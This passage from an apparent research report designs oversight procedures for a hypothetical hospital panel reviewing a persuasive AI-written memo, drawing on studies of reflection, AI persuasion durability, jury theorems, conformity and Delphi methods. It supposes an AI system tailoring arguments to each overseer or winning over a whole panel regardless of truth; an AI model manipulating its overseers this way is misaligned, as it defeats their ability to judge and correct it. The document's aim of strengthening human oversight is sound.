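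If the panel had only a right to cancel, the new bed rule would take effect unless somebody cancelled it, and the consumer evidence suggests that often nobody would. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, proposed the opposite default in 1970. Under its model law, which Sovern describes, a sale away from the seller's premises wouldn't bind buyers unless they later confirmed it in writing. The hospitals could likewise have a vote to change the bed rule lapse after two weeks unless the panel votes for the change again.

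The existing rule would then stay in place by default, which makes sense when a wrong change could kill patients and another two weeks under the old rule would do less harm. But if one vote in ten lapsed because the members were busy, the panel would lose sound changes as well as unsound ones. The hospitals should therefore schedule the second vote at the time of the first and make it easy to attend, so that a change fails only when members decide against it. A majority should be enough to confirm a change, because if all five members had to confirm it, one absent member could block it, as one spouse can block a registered divorce in China.

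Waiting before the first vote may be better still, because members who haven't yet voted have no decision to defend. Consumer Affairs Victoria cites several commentators who consider a cooling-off period a poor substitute for time before signing. The second vote would then be a backup for when the panel had already committed itself.

In either case, the system should have no contact with the members about the proposal during the wait. Someone who hasn't discussed the proposal with the system could remind each member in person that they are free to change their mind, as the sellers with more cancellations did with their buyers. The members shouldn't be able to waive the wait themselves, since a panel eager to save lives might do so as readily as a buyer who has come to collect a car. Someone outside the panel could decide which cases are urgent enough for an exemption.

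The length of the wait should depend on what the panel needs to find out. A committee of the British Parliament concluded that 14 days was too short for people who had bought a timeshare on holiday to get home, take legal advice and reach an informed decision. If the hospitals need six weeks to compare doctors' predictions of death with what happened to their patients, a panel that waited two weeks would still have to vote without that comparison.

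The new rule could also expire after, say, six months unless the panel renewed it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the AI's effect on people's policy views had disappeared five to ten months later, so the panel members might judge the memo more independently by then. They would also have records of what happened to the patients who lost their beds. The review would come too late to help those patients, so an expiry date can't replace a wait before the change takes effect.

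## Does time to reflect make people better judges of a moral argument?

A waiting period could protect the bed panel because the memo's effect on the members might fade, or because they might use the time to work out whether its argument is sound. Fading alone would probably make them less likely to accept any argument, sound or not, whereas reflection might widen the gap between their acceptance rates for sound and unsound arguments.

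### Two minutes with a strong or a weak argument

*Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) tested whether time to reflect makes people better judges of a moral argument. In the second experiment, participants read about an adult brother and sister who agree to have sex. The story leaves out most of the harm that could justify condemning them, but people tend to condemn them anyway and to resist arguments to the contrary. Participants then read either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings, and rated the behaviour either immediately or after two minutes. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among those who had the two minutes.

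The hospitals would hope for this result, because time alone seemed to make people respond to the quality of an argument. But the study had only 142 participants, split among four conditions, and the effect was small.

Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment twice at a Czech university, with 347 and then 717 students (*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*). They designed the first replication to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original. Their Czech report on the first replication, *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, lists the average ratings on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

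| | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated immediately | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Rated after two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The strong argument persuaded people slightly more than the weak one, but the difference could have been chance, and two minutes of thought did not increase it (p = 0.97). In the larger replication, the strong argument did persuade people slightly more, but the extra time again made no difference. Herec and colleagues conclude that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on the sample or the setting.

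The replications have a weakness too. The most common rating in the first one was 1, the lowest possible, so a bad argument could hardly produce lower ratings than a good one. The Czech students also condemned the siblings more strongly than the original participants did. People who are less sure of their view, as some of the panel may be, might make better use of time to reflect. The replications leave little reason to believe that a pause by itself helps people judge arguments, though they don't prove that reflection is useless.

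Other researchers have compared people who had to answer moral questions quickly with people who had to wait first. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, which covers about 1,500 people, the delay made no significant difference to moral judgments. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, people chose the utilitarian answer to dilemmas 48.6% of the time under time pressure and 45.3% of the time after a delay, a difference that could be due to chance. But these delays lasted seconds, and neither experiment compared good arguments with bad ones.

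### A pause helps whichever argument came before it

A 2023 study in the Quarterly Journal of Experimental Psychology separated the effect of time from the effect of hearing the other side. It used two versions of a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one, you can pull a switch to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the switch but reject pushing the man.

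In two of the study's four experiments, which together had about 2,000 participants, some people waited two minutes before judging. They gave much the same ratings as people who judged immediately. Others read nine arguments against the usual answer and ticked the ones they were considering. In the switch case, these people moved away from the usual answer, rating pulling the switch as less permissible. It made no difference whether they read the arguments immediately or two minutes after the dilemma.

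Judgments shifted most among people who read the arguments and then waited two minutes. On a seven-point scale, they rated pulling the switch at 3.9 in one experiment and 3.7 in the other, compared with 4.4 and 4.3 for people who judged straight after reading. The researchers think the pause gave people time to consider what they had read. In the footbridge case, where intuitions are stronger, neither the arguments nor the pause reliably changed ratings in these two experiments.

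This result is partly a warning for the hospitals. If the panel members read the memo and then wait, the wait may give the memo more time to persuade them. They should therefore hear the case for the old rule before the wait begins, so they can think about both arguments.

People may not think of the case against the usual answer by themselves. When participants in the first two experiments saw four arguments on each side, they ticked an average of about 2.1 that supported the usual answer and 1.6 that opposed it. Reading only supporting arguments had no effect, perhaps because people had already thought of similar ones.

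The experiments show that opposing arguments can shift a moral view and that a pause can add to the shift. The researchers suggest that considering the other side makes moral judgment more objective, but their experiments can't show this because they didn't vary the quality of the arguments. If the usual answer to the switch case is right, the people who moved away from it became worse judges.

Reflection may also push people towards a particular kind of answer. In their first experiment, Paxton and colleagues had some people begin with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer to come to mind is usually wrong. These people then gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. But *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive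 to moral rules but not to consequences. On the bed panel, the first kind of reflection might lead members to favour the memo, which appeals to the lives lost, and the second might lead them to favour the existing rule. The way the chair asks members to reflect could therefore affect the vote, whether or not the memo is right.

Thinking for longer may just make people more confident. According to *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies* (2023), studying moral philosophy changed students' moral views because they relied less on intuition. Deliberating more was related to greater confidence but not to a change of view. So if the panel is more confident after a wait, the hospitals shouldn't take that as a sign that it has found the right answer.

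### How long would the effect take to fade?

Even if a pause doesn't improve judgment, the AI's influence might fade if the wait is long enough. Three of the experiments measured how much of an AI's initial effect remained later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports how much remained one month after British adults talked about politics with GPT-4o.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
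|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, moral outlook | 2 weeks | 72% and 81% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, political opinions | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy opinions | about 10 months | 14% |

Other changes have also lasted two weeks. Teng and colleagues found that the moral shifts they measured did not fade significantly over that time, although their evidence was weaker. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that an AI conversation made people more willing to admit they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large after 14 days among 400 participants.

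The figures from Lyu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how long a wait would have to be. If a share *r* of the effect is left after two weeks, and it keeps fading at the same rate, the share left after *t* weeks is *r* to the power of *t*/2. It falls to a tenth when

t = 2 × ln(0.1) ÷ ln(r).

This gives about 14 weeks for the deontological shift (r = 0.72) and 22 weeks for the utilitarian one (r = 0.81). Both estimates are probably too short, because persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of the shift in political opinions remained after ten months, whereas almost none would have remained if it had kept fading at the first month's rate. Their experiment used different models and topics, so the comparison is only approximate.

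The longest study of a moral question with several follow-ups is Sheen's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*. Americans discussed legalising the sale of kidneys with GPT-3.5, which argued in favour. A control group spent about the same time, roughly four minutes, writing down their own views. Of the 632 people who began, 350 were still taking part 18 weeks later.

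Right after the conversation, the attitudes of people who had talked to the AI had moved 0.42 standard deviations further than the control group's. The difference was 0.26 after a week and 0.14 after seven weeks, by which time it could have been chance. The difference at 18 weeks could also have been chance (p = 0.15), and the study was by then too small to tell whether the effect had disappeared or a modest part of it remained. Sheen sees evidence of lasting change because people who had talked to the AI still favoured kidney markets more at 18 weeks than they had at the start, averaging 4.27 on a nine-point scale compared with 3.95, but comparing their change with the control group's is a better test.

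In Sheen's second experiment, people talked to the newer GPT-4o about kidney markets or free trade. This time the difference from the control group was no longer significant after only one week. How quickly the effect fades therefore varies a good deal between studies, and the hospitals couldn't pick a date by which the memo's influence would be gone. To be reasonably safe, they would have to wait several months.

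If the memo is right, patients would keep dying under a bad rule during those months, and the panel might then reject the change only because it had forgotten why the memo was convincing. Waiting for arguments to fade would improve judgment only if bad reasons faded faster than good ones. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), which compared an AI dialogue with a textbook as ways of correcting myths, hints that this might happen. The dialogue worked better at first but had lost much of its advantage two months later, though both groups still held more accurate beliefs than people who had received neither. One explanation is that the conversation made the information feel clearer, and this feeling faded while some of the information stayed. But the researchers also suggest that the effects of any single lesson may wear off naturally. Nobody has tested whether unsound moral arguments fade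 faster than sound ones.

### What should the panel do while it waits?

Because fading is so unreliable, the hospitals should give the members specific things to do during the wait. Only the first of the four suggestions below has much direct support from experiments on moral judgment, and those experiments used a slightly different task.

At the start of the wait, each member could write the best case for the side they now reject. Most members who had found the memo convincing would argue for keeping the rule. In the 2023 trolley experiments, people only read and ticked opposing arguments that the researchers had written. Writing may make people think harder, but a persuaded member might write a weak case, so it would help them to read a sincere opponent's case first. Just asking members to write down their thoughts is unlikely to do much. Sheen's control group wrote 50 to 200 words defending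 their own position, and their attitudes didn't change.

The members could also consult people who haven't heard from the system, such as an intensive-care doctor at another hospital. The closest test is Berger and colleagues' experiment, in which tiebreakers who hadn't seen the AI's answer slightly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The questions had factual answers, so the result might not hold for moral ones. A member who begins by retelling the memo would pass on its persuasive effect. It would be better to describe the two patients and the choice between them, ask what the doctor would do and why, and only then mention the memo.

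Nobody has tested whether keeping the system away from the members during a wait improves their verdict. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. It followed people who judged whether information was true, first with an AI's help and then without it. The AI helped while it was available, but their unaided accuracy on new items fell steadily over four weeks. If something similar happens with moral judgment, a panel that works with the system every day may need practice in deciding cases without it. If the members need facts from the system during the wait, someone outside the panel could request the records and pass on the figures without the system's commentary.

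Finally, at the end of the wait, each member could privately write down which bed rule they would choose if the hospitals had none, and why, before looking at the memo or their first vote. This too is untested, but another of Sheen's findings suggests why it might help. A week after the conversation, people who remembered the AI's arguments accurately had been no more persuaded than people who didn't. Some members may likewise keep the memo's conclusion after forgetting its reasons. Forgetting an argument doesn't make it unsound, so these members should reread both cases before they vote. But if they still can't explain what in the memo convinced them, they have good reason not to vote for the change yet.

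## Are several overseers harder to mislead than one?

The bed panel has five members, so if one is still wrongly convinced after the wait, the other four can outvote that person. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority vote offers this protection. His jury theorem covers a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes competence, meaning that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and independence, meaning that learning whether one member is right gives no clue about whether another is. If both conditions hold, a majority's chance of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

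The theorem applies to moral questions only if they have correct answers, which some philosophers deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), those answers could depend on human beings, as long as the vote doesn't create them. For example, if the right bed rule is the one that patients would agree to under fair conditions, the panel can still choose the wrong rule.

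Suppose that each member accepts an unsound argument with probability 0.4, and that the members err independently. A majority accepts the argument when three, four or five members do, which has a probability of

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four members err. The panel of five therefore accepts 32% of unsound arguments, compared with 40% for a single overseer. A panel of 25 would accept 15%.

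This gain depends on each member being more likely than not to reject a misleading argument. If an argument fools each member with probability 0.7, a majority of five accepts it 84% of the time, so the hospitals would do better to ask one member chosen at random.

### When one system addresses the whole panel

Members who vote in secret and never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes if something has influenced them all, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or even a hot room. The bed panel's members have all read the same memo from the same system, so an unsound argument that has misled one of them is more likely to mislead the others.

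Suppose half of the system's unsound arguments are tempting and fool each member with probability 0.7, while the other half are clumsy and fool each member with probability 0.1. Each member still accepts 40% of unsound arguments overall. But a majority of the panel accepts 84% of the tempting ones and 1% of the clumsy ones, or 42% altogether, so the panel is now slightly easier to mislead than a single overseer. Enlarging the panel to 25 members would raise the total to 49%, because it would catch the clumsy arguments but miss almost all the tempting ones.

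Another way to see the problem is to ask how many independent people the panel is worth. If *K* members make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the share of them who err varies as much as it would among

K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent members. In this example ρ is 0.375, so the five members are worth only two independent ones, and even a hundred would be worth fewer than three. *SLMJury* (2026) uses the same relationship to explain a disappointing result with AI judges that marked answers as right or wrong. The top judges shared most of their mistakes. The best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

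*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that shared evidence limits how reliable any jury can be. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. However many jurors there are, the chance that a majority is right can only approach the chance that the evidence would lead an ideal observer to the truth. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start and the evidence misleads in 10% of cases, even a unanimous jury of a thousand has about a 10% chance of being wrong.

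The bed panel's evidence includes whatever the system selected for the memo. If the memo leaves out how often doctors' predictions of death are wrong, a sixth careful reader probably won't discover the figure. Hospital records that the system didn't select would help more than another member.

Separate private conversations with the system wouldn't make the members independent either. The system could give each member the version of its case most likely to convince that person. The five members would then have different reasons for the same conclusion, all shaped by the system's possibly mistaken outlook.

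### How many votes should a change need?

Suppose each member accepts a sound argument with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The table shows what happens when the hospitals require more votes for a change. The last column uses the mix of tempting and clumsy arguments.

| Votes needed | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound accepted, independent errors | Unsound accepted, half of them tempting |
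|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer deciding alone | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Three of five | 94% | 32% | 42% |
| Four of five | 74% | 9% | 26% |
| Five of five | 33% | 1% | 8% |

If members' errors are independent, d′, a measure of how well sound arguments are distinguished from unsound ones, is about 2 under all three panel rules, compared with 1.1 for a single overseer. So having five members improves judgment, while the number of votes required mainly determines how cautious the panel is. If some arguments appeal to every member, requiring unanimity lets through 8% of unsound arguments instead of 1%, and still rejects two-thirds of the sound ones.

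The hospitals could require more votes for the more dangerous kind of change. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan describes a precedent in the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases under ancient Jewish law. The court could acquit by a majority of one but needed a majority of two to convict. The hospitals might require four votes to weaken a protection for patients and three to restore it.

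Requiring unanimity can also change how people vote. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that it can lead jurors to convict the innocent. A juror's vote to acquit affects the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who reasons this way may conclude that so many colleagues are unlikely to be wrong, and convict despite having doubts. A doubtful panel member could accept the memo for the same reason. Real people may not reason so strategically, and many want to vote for what they believe. The table's figures for unanimity hold only if panel members vote that way.

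The hospitals must also decide what the panel votes on. Suppose the memo's conclusion needs two premises: that time of arrival shouldn't decide who lives, and that doctors' predictions are reliable enough to use instead. Two members accept both premises, one accepts only the premise about arrival, one accepts only the premise about predictions, and one accepts neither. Each premise has a majority of three, but only two members support the change.

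According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a group should vote on the premises or the conclusion depends roughly on which of them its members judge well. An intensive-care panel may be better at judging doctors' predictions than the ethics of queueing. The hospitals should choose the procedure before the memo arrives, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the result they want. A cautious option is to require a majority for each premise and for the change itself.

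### When a unanimous vote is a warning

The Sanhedrin also had a stranger rule that freed the defendant if every judge voted to convict. Dewan explains this as a defence against capture, in which a powerful person forces the judges to agree. A court captured this way always votes unanimously, so a single dissent is a sign that the judges were thinking for themselves.

The same reasoning applies to a system that can persuade a whole panel whether or not its argument is sound. With the acceptance probabilities above and independent members, a unanimous vote is 32 times as likely when the argument is sound as when it is unsound. A vote of four to one is 5.3 times as likely. Now suppose there is a probability λ that the system has won over all five members regardless of the truth. The ratio for a unanimous vote becomes

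(0.328(1 − λ) + λ) ÷ (0.010(1 − λ) + λ).

The ratio for a four-to-one vote stays at 5.3 as λ rises, because a panel that the system has completely won over doesn't split. Once λ is above about 6%, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than a four-to-one vote, and at 10% its ratio is only 3.6.

The hospitals shouldn't copy the Sanhedrin's rule, because members could defeat it by asking one member to cast a token vote against the change. The rule would also block changes so clearly right that everybody supports them. The hospitals would do better to treat quick agreement with the system as a reason for an extra check. This would still miss a system that reliably persuades four members but not the fifth. Dewan makes a similar point about courts that a government has packed with a loyal majority, where dissent continues but makes no difference.

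### What happened when judges voted

Carro and colleagues studied voting by reanalysing answers from their debate experiments. They sorted 216 people who had judged debates individually into 72 artificial groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. By majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before reading the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

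Much of this improvement came from the debates. Among the 216 individuals, 19.9% switched to the right answer and 6.9% switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points, compared with 19 points for the groups. Condorcet's theorem helps explain why the groups gained more. A majority vote tends to be less accurate than the individual voters when they are right less than half the time, as these judges were before the debates, and more accurate when they are right more than half the time, as they were afterwards. If three independent voters are each right 59% of the time, the individuals' average after the debates, the theorem predicts that the majority will be right 63% of the time, close to what the researchers found.

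Weighting votes by confidence produced only two more right answers among the 72 groups, so the evidence for it is thin. Confident people were right more often in the debate and human discussion experiments, where those who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. But people who heard from a single AI consultant became much more confident without becoming more accurate. If the bed panel had heard only the memo, weighting by confidence could give the most influence to the members the system had persuaded most.

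Discussion didn't clearly improve people's accuracy. In one of the experiments, 127 people discussed the debate by text in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before and 62.2% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

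The researchers also tested panels of AI judges, giving some a true background belief about the subject and others a false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Part of this fall may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong. If a panel of overseers failed to agree, the old rule would stay in place. Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven didn't significantly improve final accuracy under any method the researchers compared.

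### How discussion can spread a mistake

One danger is conformity, in which people give up their own view because others disagree. Among the AI judges that had to reach a consensus, those in the minority switched sides 53.8% of the time and those in the majority only 5.1%. Without that requirement, the figures were 25.1% and 8.2%. In these panels, judges in the minority gave up correct answers somewhat more often than incorrect ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The percentages for AI judges may not carry over to people.

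People conform too. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, participants sometimes publicly agreed with a majority that was plainly wrong, but did so much less often when even one other person dissented. In *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, Cohen and Berryessa (2026) tested dissent in seven mock juries, each with five participants and an accomplice of the researchers. The accomplice dissented whenever the other five agreed, which happened in six juries. All six participants who had initially chosen "not guilty" changed to "guilty", although the researchers had expected her arguments about reasonable doubt to move people towards "not guilty".

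This was a small pilot study without a comparison group, and Cohen and Berryessa point out that a changed verdict doesn't show whether a juror gave in or found the others' reasons convincing. They also cite research in which some real jurors voted with the majority while privately preferring a different verdict. The bed panel can reduce the pressure to conform by voting privately before and after it talks. The chair can then ask anyone who switched to write down which fact or reason changed their mind.

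Polarization is a different problem, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leaned. Suppose each of the five members knows a different reason for changing the bed rule, and they all know the same reason for keeping it. After they share their reasons, each has five for the change and one against. They will be more confident, but only because the group's initial lean determined which reasons came up.

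All five reasons may also have come from the memo. If each member repeats a different part of it, the panel may seem to have five independent lines of support when it has only one source. The chair could ask members where each point came from and count everything from the memo as one source.

Groups can also neglect information that only one member holds. A nurse on the panel may remember two patients who recovered after their doctors had given up. Only the nurse can bring up those patients, while any member can repeat or confirm the survival figures in the memo, which everyone has read. In Córdova and colleagues' hiring experiment, groups had to pool such facts to identify the best candidate, and most groups without an AI's help failed to unite behind that candidate. Before the discussion, each panel member could therefore write down anything relevant that the memo doesn't mention, and the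 chair could read these notes out before anyone gives an opinion.

### When talking helps

Discussion works best when one member can show the others something they can check. If the nurse finds the two patients' records, her colleagues don't need to trust her memory or defer to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes useful deliberation as sharing sources, which makes members' judgments less independent but can make each member more competent. If four members are relying on the memo and one has evidence that it is misleading, sharing that evidence is worth some loss of independence.

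In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018), people discussed general-knowledge questions face to face in small groups, and the researchers pooled the groups' answers. A minute of discussion made the pooled answers more accurate than those from people answering alone. Members could correct each other's mistakes, and because the groups didn't talk to each other, a mistake that spread through one group couldn't reach the rest.

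This seems to conflict with Carro and colleagues' finding that discussion added nothing. The difference may be that members of Navajas and colleagues' groups brought different knowledge to the questions, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants had just read the same debate on an unfamiliar subject. The bed panel would be like Carro and colleagues' participants if its members had only the memo to discuss. Several panels at different hospitals could discuss the proposal separately and then pool their votes, but this would prevent only mistakes that arise in discussion. If every panel read the same misleading memo, it could still mislead them all.

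Moral questions are even harder, because when members disagree about how much weight arrival time deserves, agreement after a long discussion may only reflect who was most persistent. After the choice of members, the next safeguard to consider is therefore a more structured way of exchanging views.

### Who should sit on the panel, and who should hear the AI?

The hospitals should look for members who would go wrong for different reasons. An intensive-care doctor, a nurse, a statistician, a former patient and someone trained in ethics would notice different flaws in the memo. Members can be equally reliable while relying on different knowledge, so this diversity doesn't require lower standards. The Computational Model Library's *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries* describes a simulation in which diversity also reduces repetition in a jury's discussion. If one group holds particularly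 strong evidence, the jury may need someone from that group to reach the right verdict. For the bed rule, that group could be the nurses who care for patients after a doctor has predicted death.

Carro and colleagues' results with panels of AI judges offer some support for mixing members. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed-model panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but lowered that of panels of seven identical models from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges on the mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the researchers can't say whether the backgrounds or the models explain the result.

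Members with different backgrounds could still come to think alike if they all spend months working with the same system. The hospitals could reserve some panel seats for people who don't use it. They could also let only some members discuss the proposal with the system, while the others read a written summary.

Suppose that three members of a five-person panel question the system and two read the summary. Each questioner has a 70% chance of accepting a tempting but unsound argument, each reader has a 30% chance, and all five judge independently once the argument is fixed. A simple majority would accept the argument 58% of the time, compared with 84% if all five had questioned the system. Requiring the majority to include at least one reader would lower the figure to 42%. If questioners and readers each accepted 80% of sound arguments, this requirement would reduce the share of sound arguments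 the panel accepts only slightly, from 94% to 92%. But if the short summary led each reader to accept only 60% of sound arguments, the panel would accept 79%.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has tested such a divided panel against a persuasive AI. Much would depend on the summary, which a person outside the panel should write, since one written by the system could be as persuasive as the memo. It should set out the proposal, the main reasons on both sides and the evidence for each. A faithful summary of a misleading memo would still mislead, so the readers also need records or expert opinions that didn't come through the system. They should be able to send the system written questions through the summary's author, because the questioners may otherwise learn something important that the readers never see.

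The two groups should vote before they talk to each other. Otherwise the questioners may pass the system's case on to the readers. If the questioners then support the change and the readers oppose it, the chair can ask the questioners what they heard that the summary leaves out. The readers can check any fact they name. If the questioners can't name anything, the hospitals have reason to suspect that something in the conversation other than the system's reasons persuaded them.

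## How do Delphi and nominal-group procedures keep judgments independent?

Voting before discussion prevents group members from swaying each other's first votes, but also from learning from each other before they vote. The Delphi procedure and the nominal group technique try to keep the benefits of discussion while reducing the pressure to agree. In both, people first write down their views alone and answer privately at the end. The two procedures differ mainly in how people exchange reasons in between.

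### How each procedure works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s for military forecasting. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes it as a way to get the most reliable consensus from experts, using a series of questionnaires with "controlled opinion feedback".

The experts in a Delphi procedure never meet. A coordinator sends each of them the question and some background material, and each returns an estimate, usually with reasons. The coordinator then sends everyone a summary that doesn't show who gave which answer, and asks for revised estimates. Helmer's version in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) has four questionnaires, and the coordinator invites anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it.

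The process stops after a preset number of rounds or when the answers are close enough. Researchers often define consensus as 70 to 80% agreement, a threshold that Speed and Metwally (2025) call arbitrary in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*.

Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven introduced the nominal group technique in the early 1970s for people who can meet in one room. Dunham's user guide, *Nominal Group Technique* (1998), describes four steps. Members silently write down their ideas, then take turns reading them out while someone records them. The group discusses each idea to clarify and evaluate it. Finally, members rate the ideas privately, and the ratings determine the group's decision. The HTA Glossary describes a longer version for 9 to 12 experts, who see the combined ranking, discuss it and rank the ideas again.

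Each step limits a different way in which one person's view can shape another's.

| Step | Procedure | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Writing alone first | Both | Following whoever speaks first |
| Answers without names | Delphi | Deferring to senior colleagues, or fearing to contradict them |
| Taking turns to share ideas | Nominal group | Talkative members crowding out quiet ones |
| Private final answer | Both | Going along with the majority in public |

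Neither procedure can undo an influence that reached everyone before they wrote anything down. The hospitals therefore need to collect the members' answers before they read the memo.

### Do groups that use them judge better?

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of combining opinions. Delphi was more accurate than pooling the answers of people who worked alone in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. But it didn't consistently beat other structured procedures.

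These counts don't show how large the gains were, and Rowe and Wright warn that laboratory versions of Delphi differ in important ways from the original. In the dissertation *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) points out that people who worked alone often answered only once, while the Delphi groups could reconsider. Some of Delphi's advantage may therefore come from having a second try.

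A 1973 experiment by David Gustafson, Delbecq and two colleagues compared exchanging views in writing, as in Delphi, with discussing them aloud, as in a nominal group. By Becker's account, written feedback made estimates no more accurate than those of people working alone, while discussion made them significantly more accurate. The groups were very small, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from written feedback. Gustafson and Delbecq also later co-wrote a guide to the nominal group technique, so they weren't neutral judges of it.

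### Does feedback correct mistakes or only produce agreement?

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how feedback about other people's answers affected the estimates of 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and estimated facts such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for coming close. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing, depending on the question.

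Feedback brought the students' estimates much closer together without significantly reducing the error of the group's combined estimate. Students became more confident, but the true answer ended up further from the middle of the group's estimates, especially when they saw only the average.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps explain this result:

(error of the group's average)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the estimates.

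Suppose the true number is 180, and two people guess 100 and 300. Their average is 200, which is 20 too high. After seeing each other's guesses, they revise their own to 190 and 210. Each person is now much closer to the truth, but their average is still 20 too high. The wide gap between the original guesses showed how uncertain the pair were. The new guesses look precise, even though the true number no longer falls between them.

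In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that feedback can improve the group's average too. They put some of their 1,360 participants into networks of 40, where each person saw the average answer of four others and could revise twice. The spread of answers fell by 43%, but the error of the group's average also fell, by 10% overall and in 12 of the 13 networks. This is probably because people who started closer to the truth changed their answers less, so they drew the others towards it. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such an improvement.

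The researchers also built networks in which one randomly chosen person was connected to everyone else, and the others saw only that person's answers. These groups moved towards the central person's view. When this pulled them towards the truth, the error of the group's average fell by 43%, and when it pulled them away, the error rose by 19%. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether influence helps depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as on the shape of the network.

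The bed panel resembles a network with a central person, because all its members hear from the same system. A Delphi coordinator could become a second centre, since members learn each other's views only through the coordinator's summary. The coordinator should therefore show every member all five answers rather than an average or a summary.

The panel's final decision is also a yes-or-no vote, and Becker warns that feedback may work differently with such votes. When people estimate a number, the more confident ones tend to be more accurate. On yes-or-no questions, this seems true only when the majority is already right, so sharing votes could strengthen a majority's mistake. The members could rate the proposal on a scale until the final vote, which would at least show how strongly each member leans, though they would still be judging a moral question rather than estimating a known quantity.

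### When agreement isn't accuracy

Pooling people's estimates of a fact works best when some guess too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel out. But moral errors may all be in the same direction. If all five members undervalue patients who can't speak for themselves, averaging their ratings won't correct the error. Lorenz and colleagues presume that people follow each other even more on questions without a fixed answer, but they didn't test this.

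Stopping only when the members agree is therefore risky. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that answers usually converge from round to round. A coordinator who keeps asking until the members agree will probably get agreement eventually, even if nobody has learned anything. The hospitals should fix the number of rounds beforehand and accept any remaining disagreement.

Helmer's rule about outlying answers also needs changing. On a panel of five, it would usually require only the members with the highest and lowest ratings to justify them, which makes it easier to give up an unusual view than to keep it. A nurse may be an outlier because she has seen something the others haven't, so the three members in the middle should have to respond to her reason in writing.

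*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's resistance to others' answers to improve group estimates. With factual questions, researchers can check whether the people who resist are more accurate. But a panel member who never changes their rating on a moral question could be perceptive or dogmatic, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

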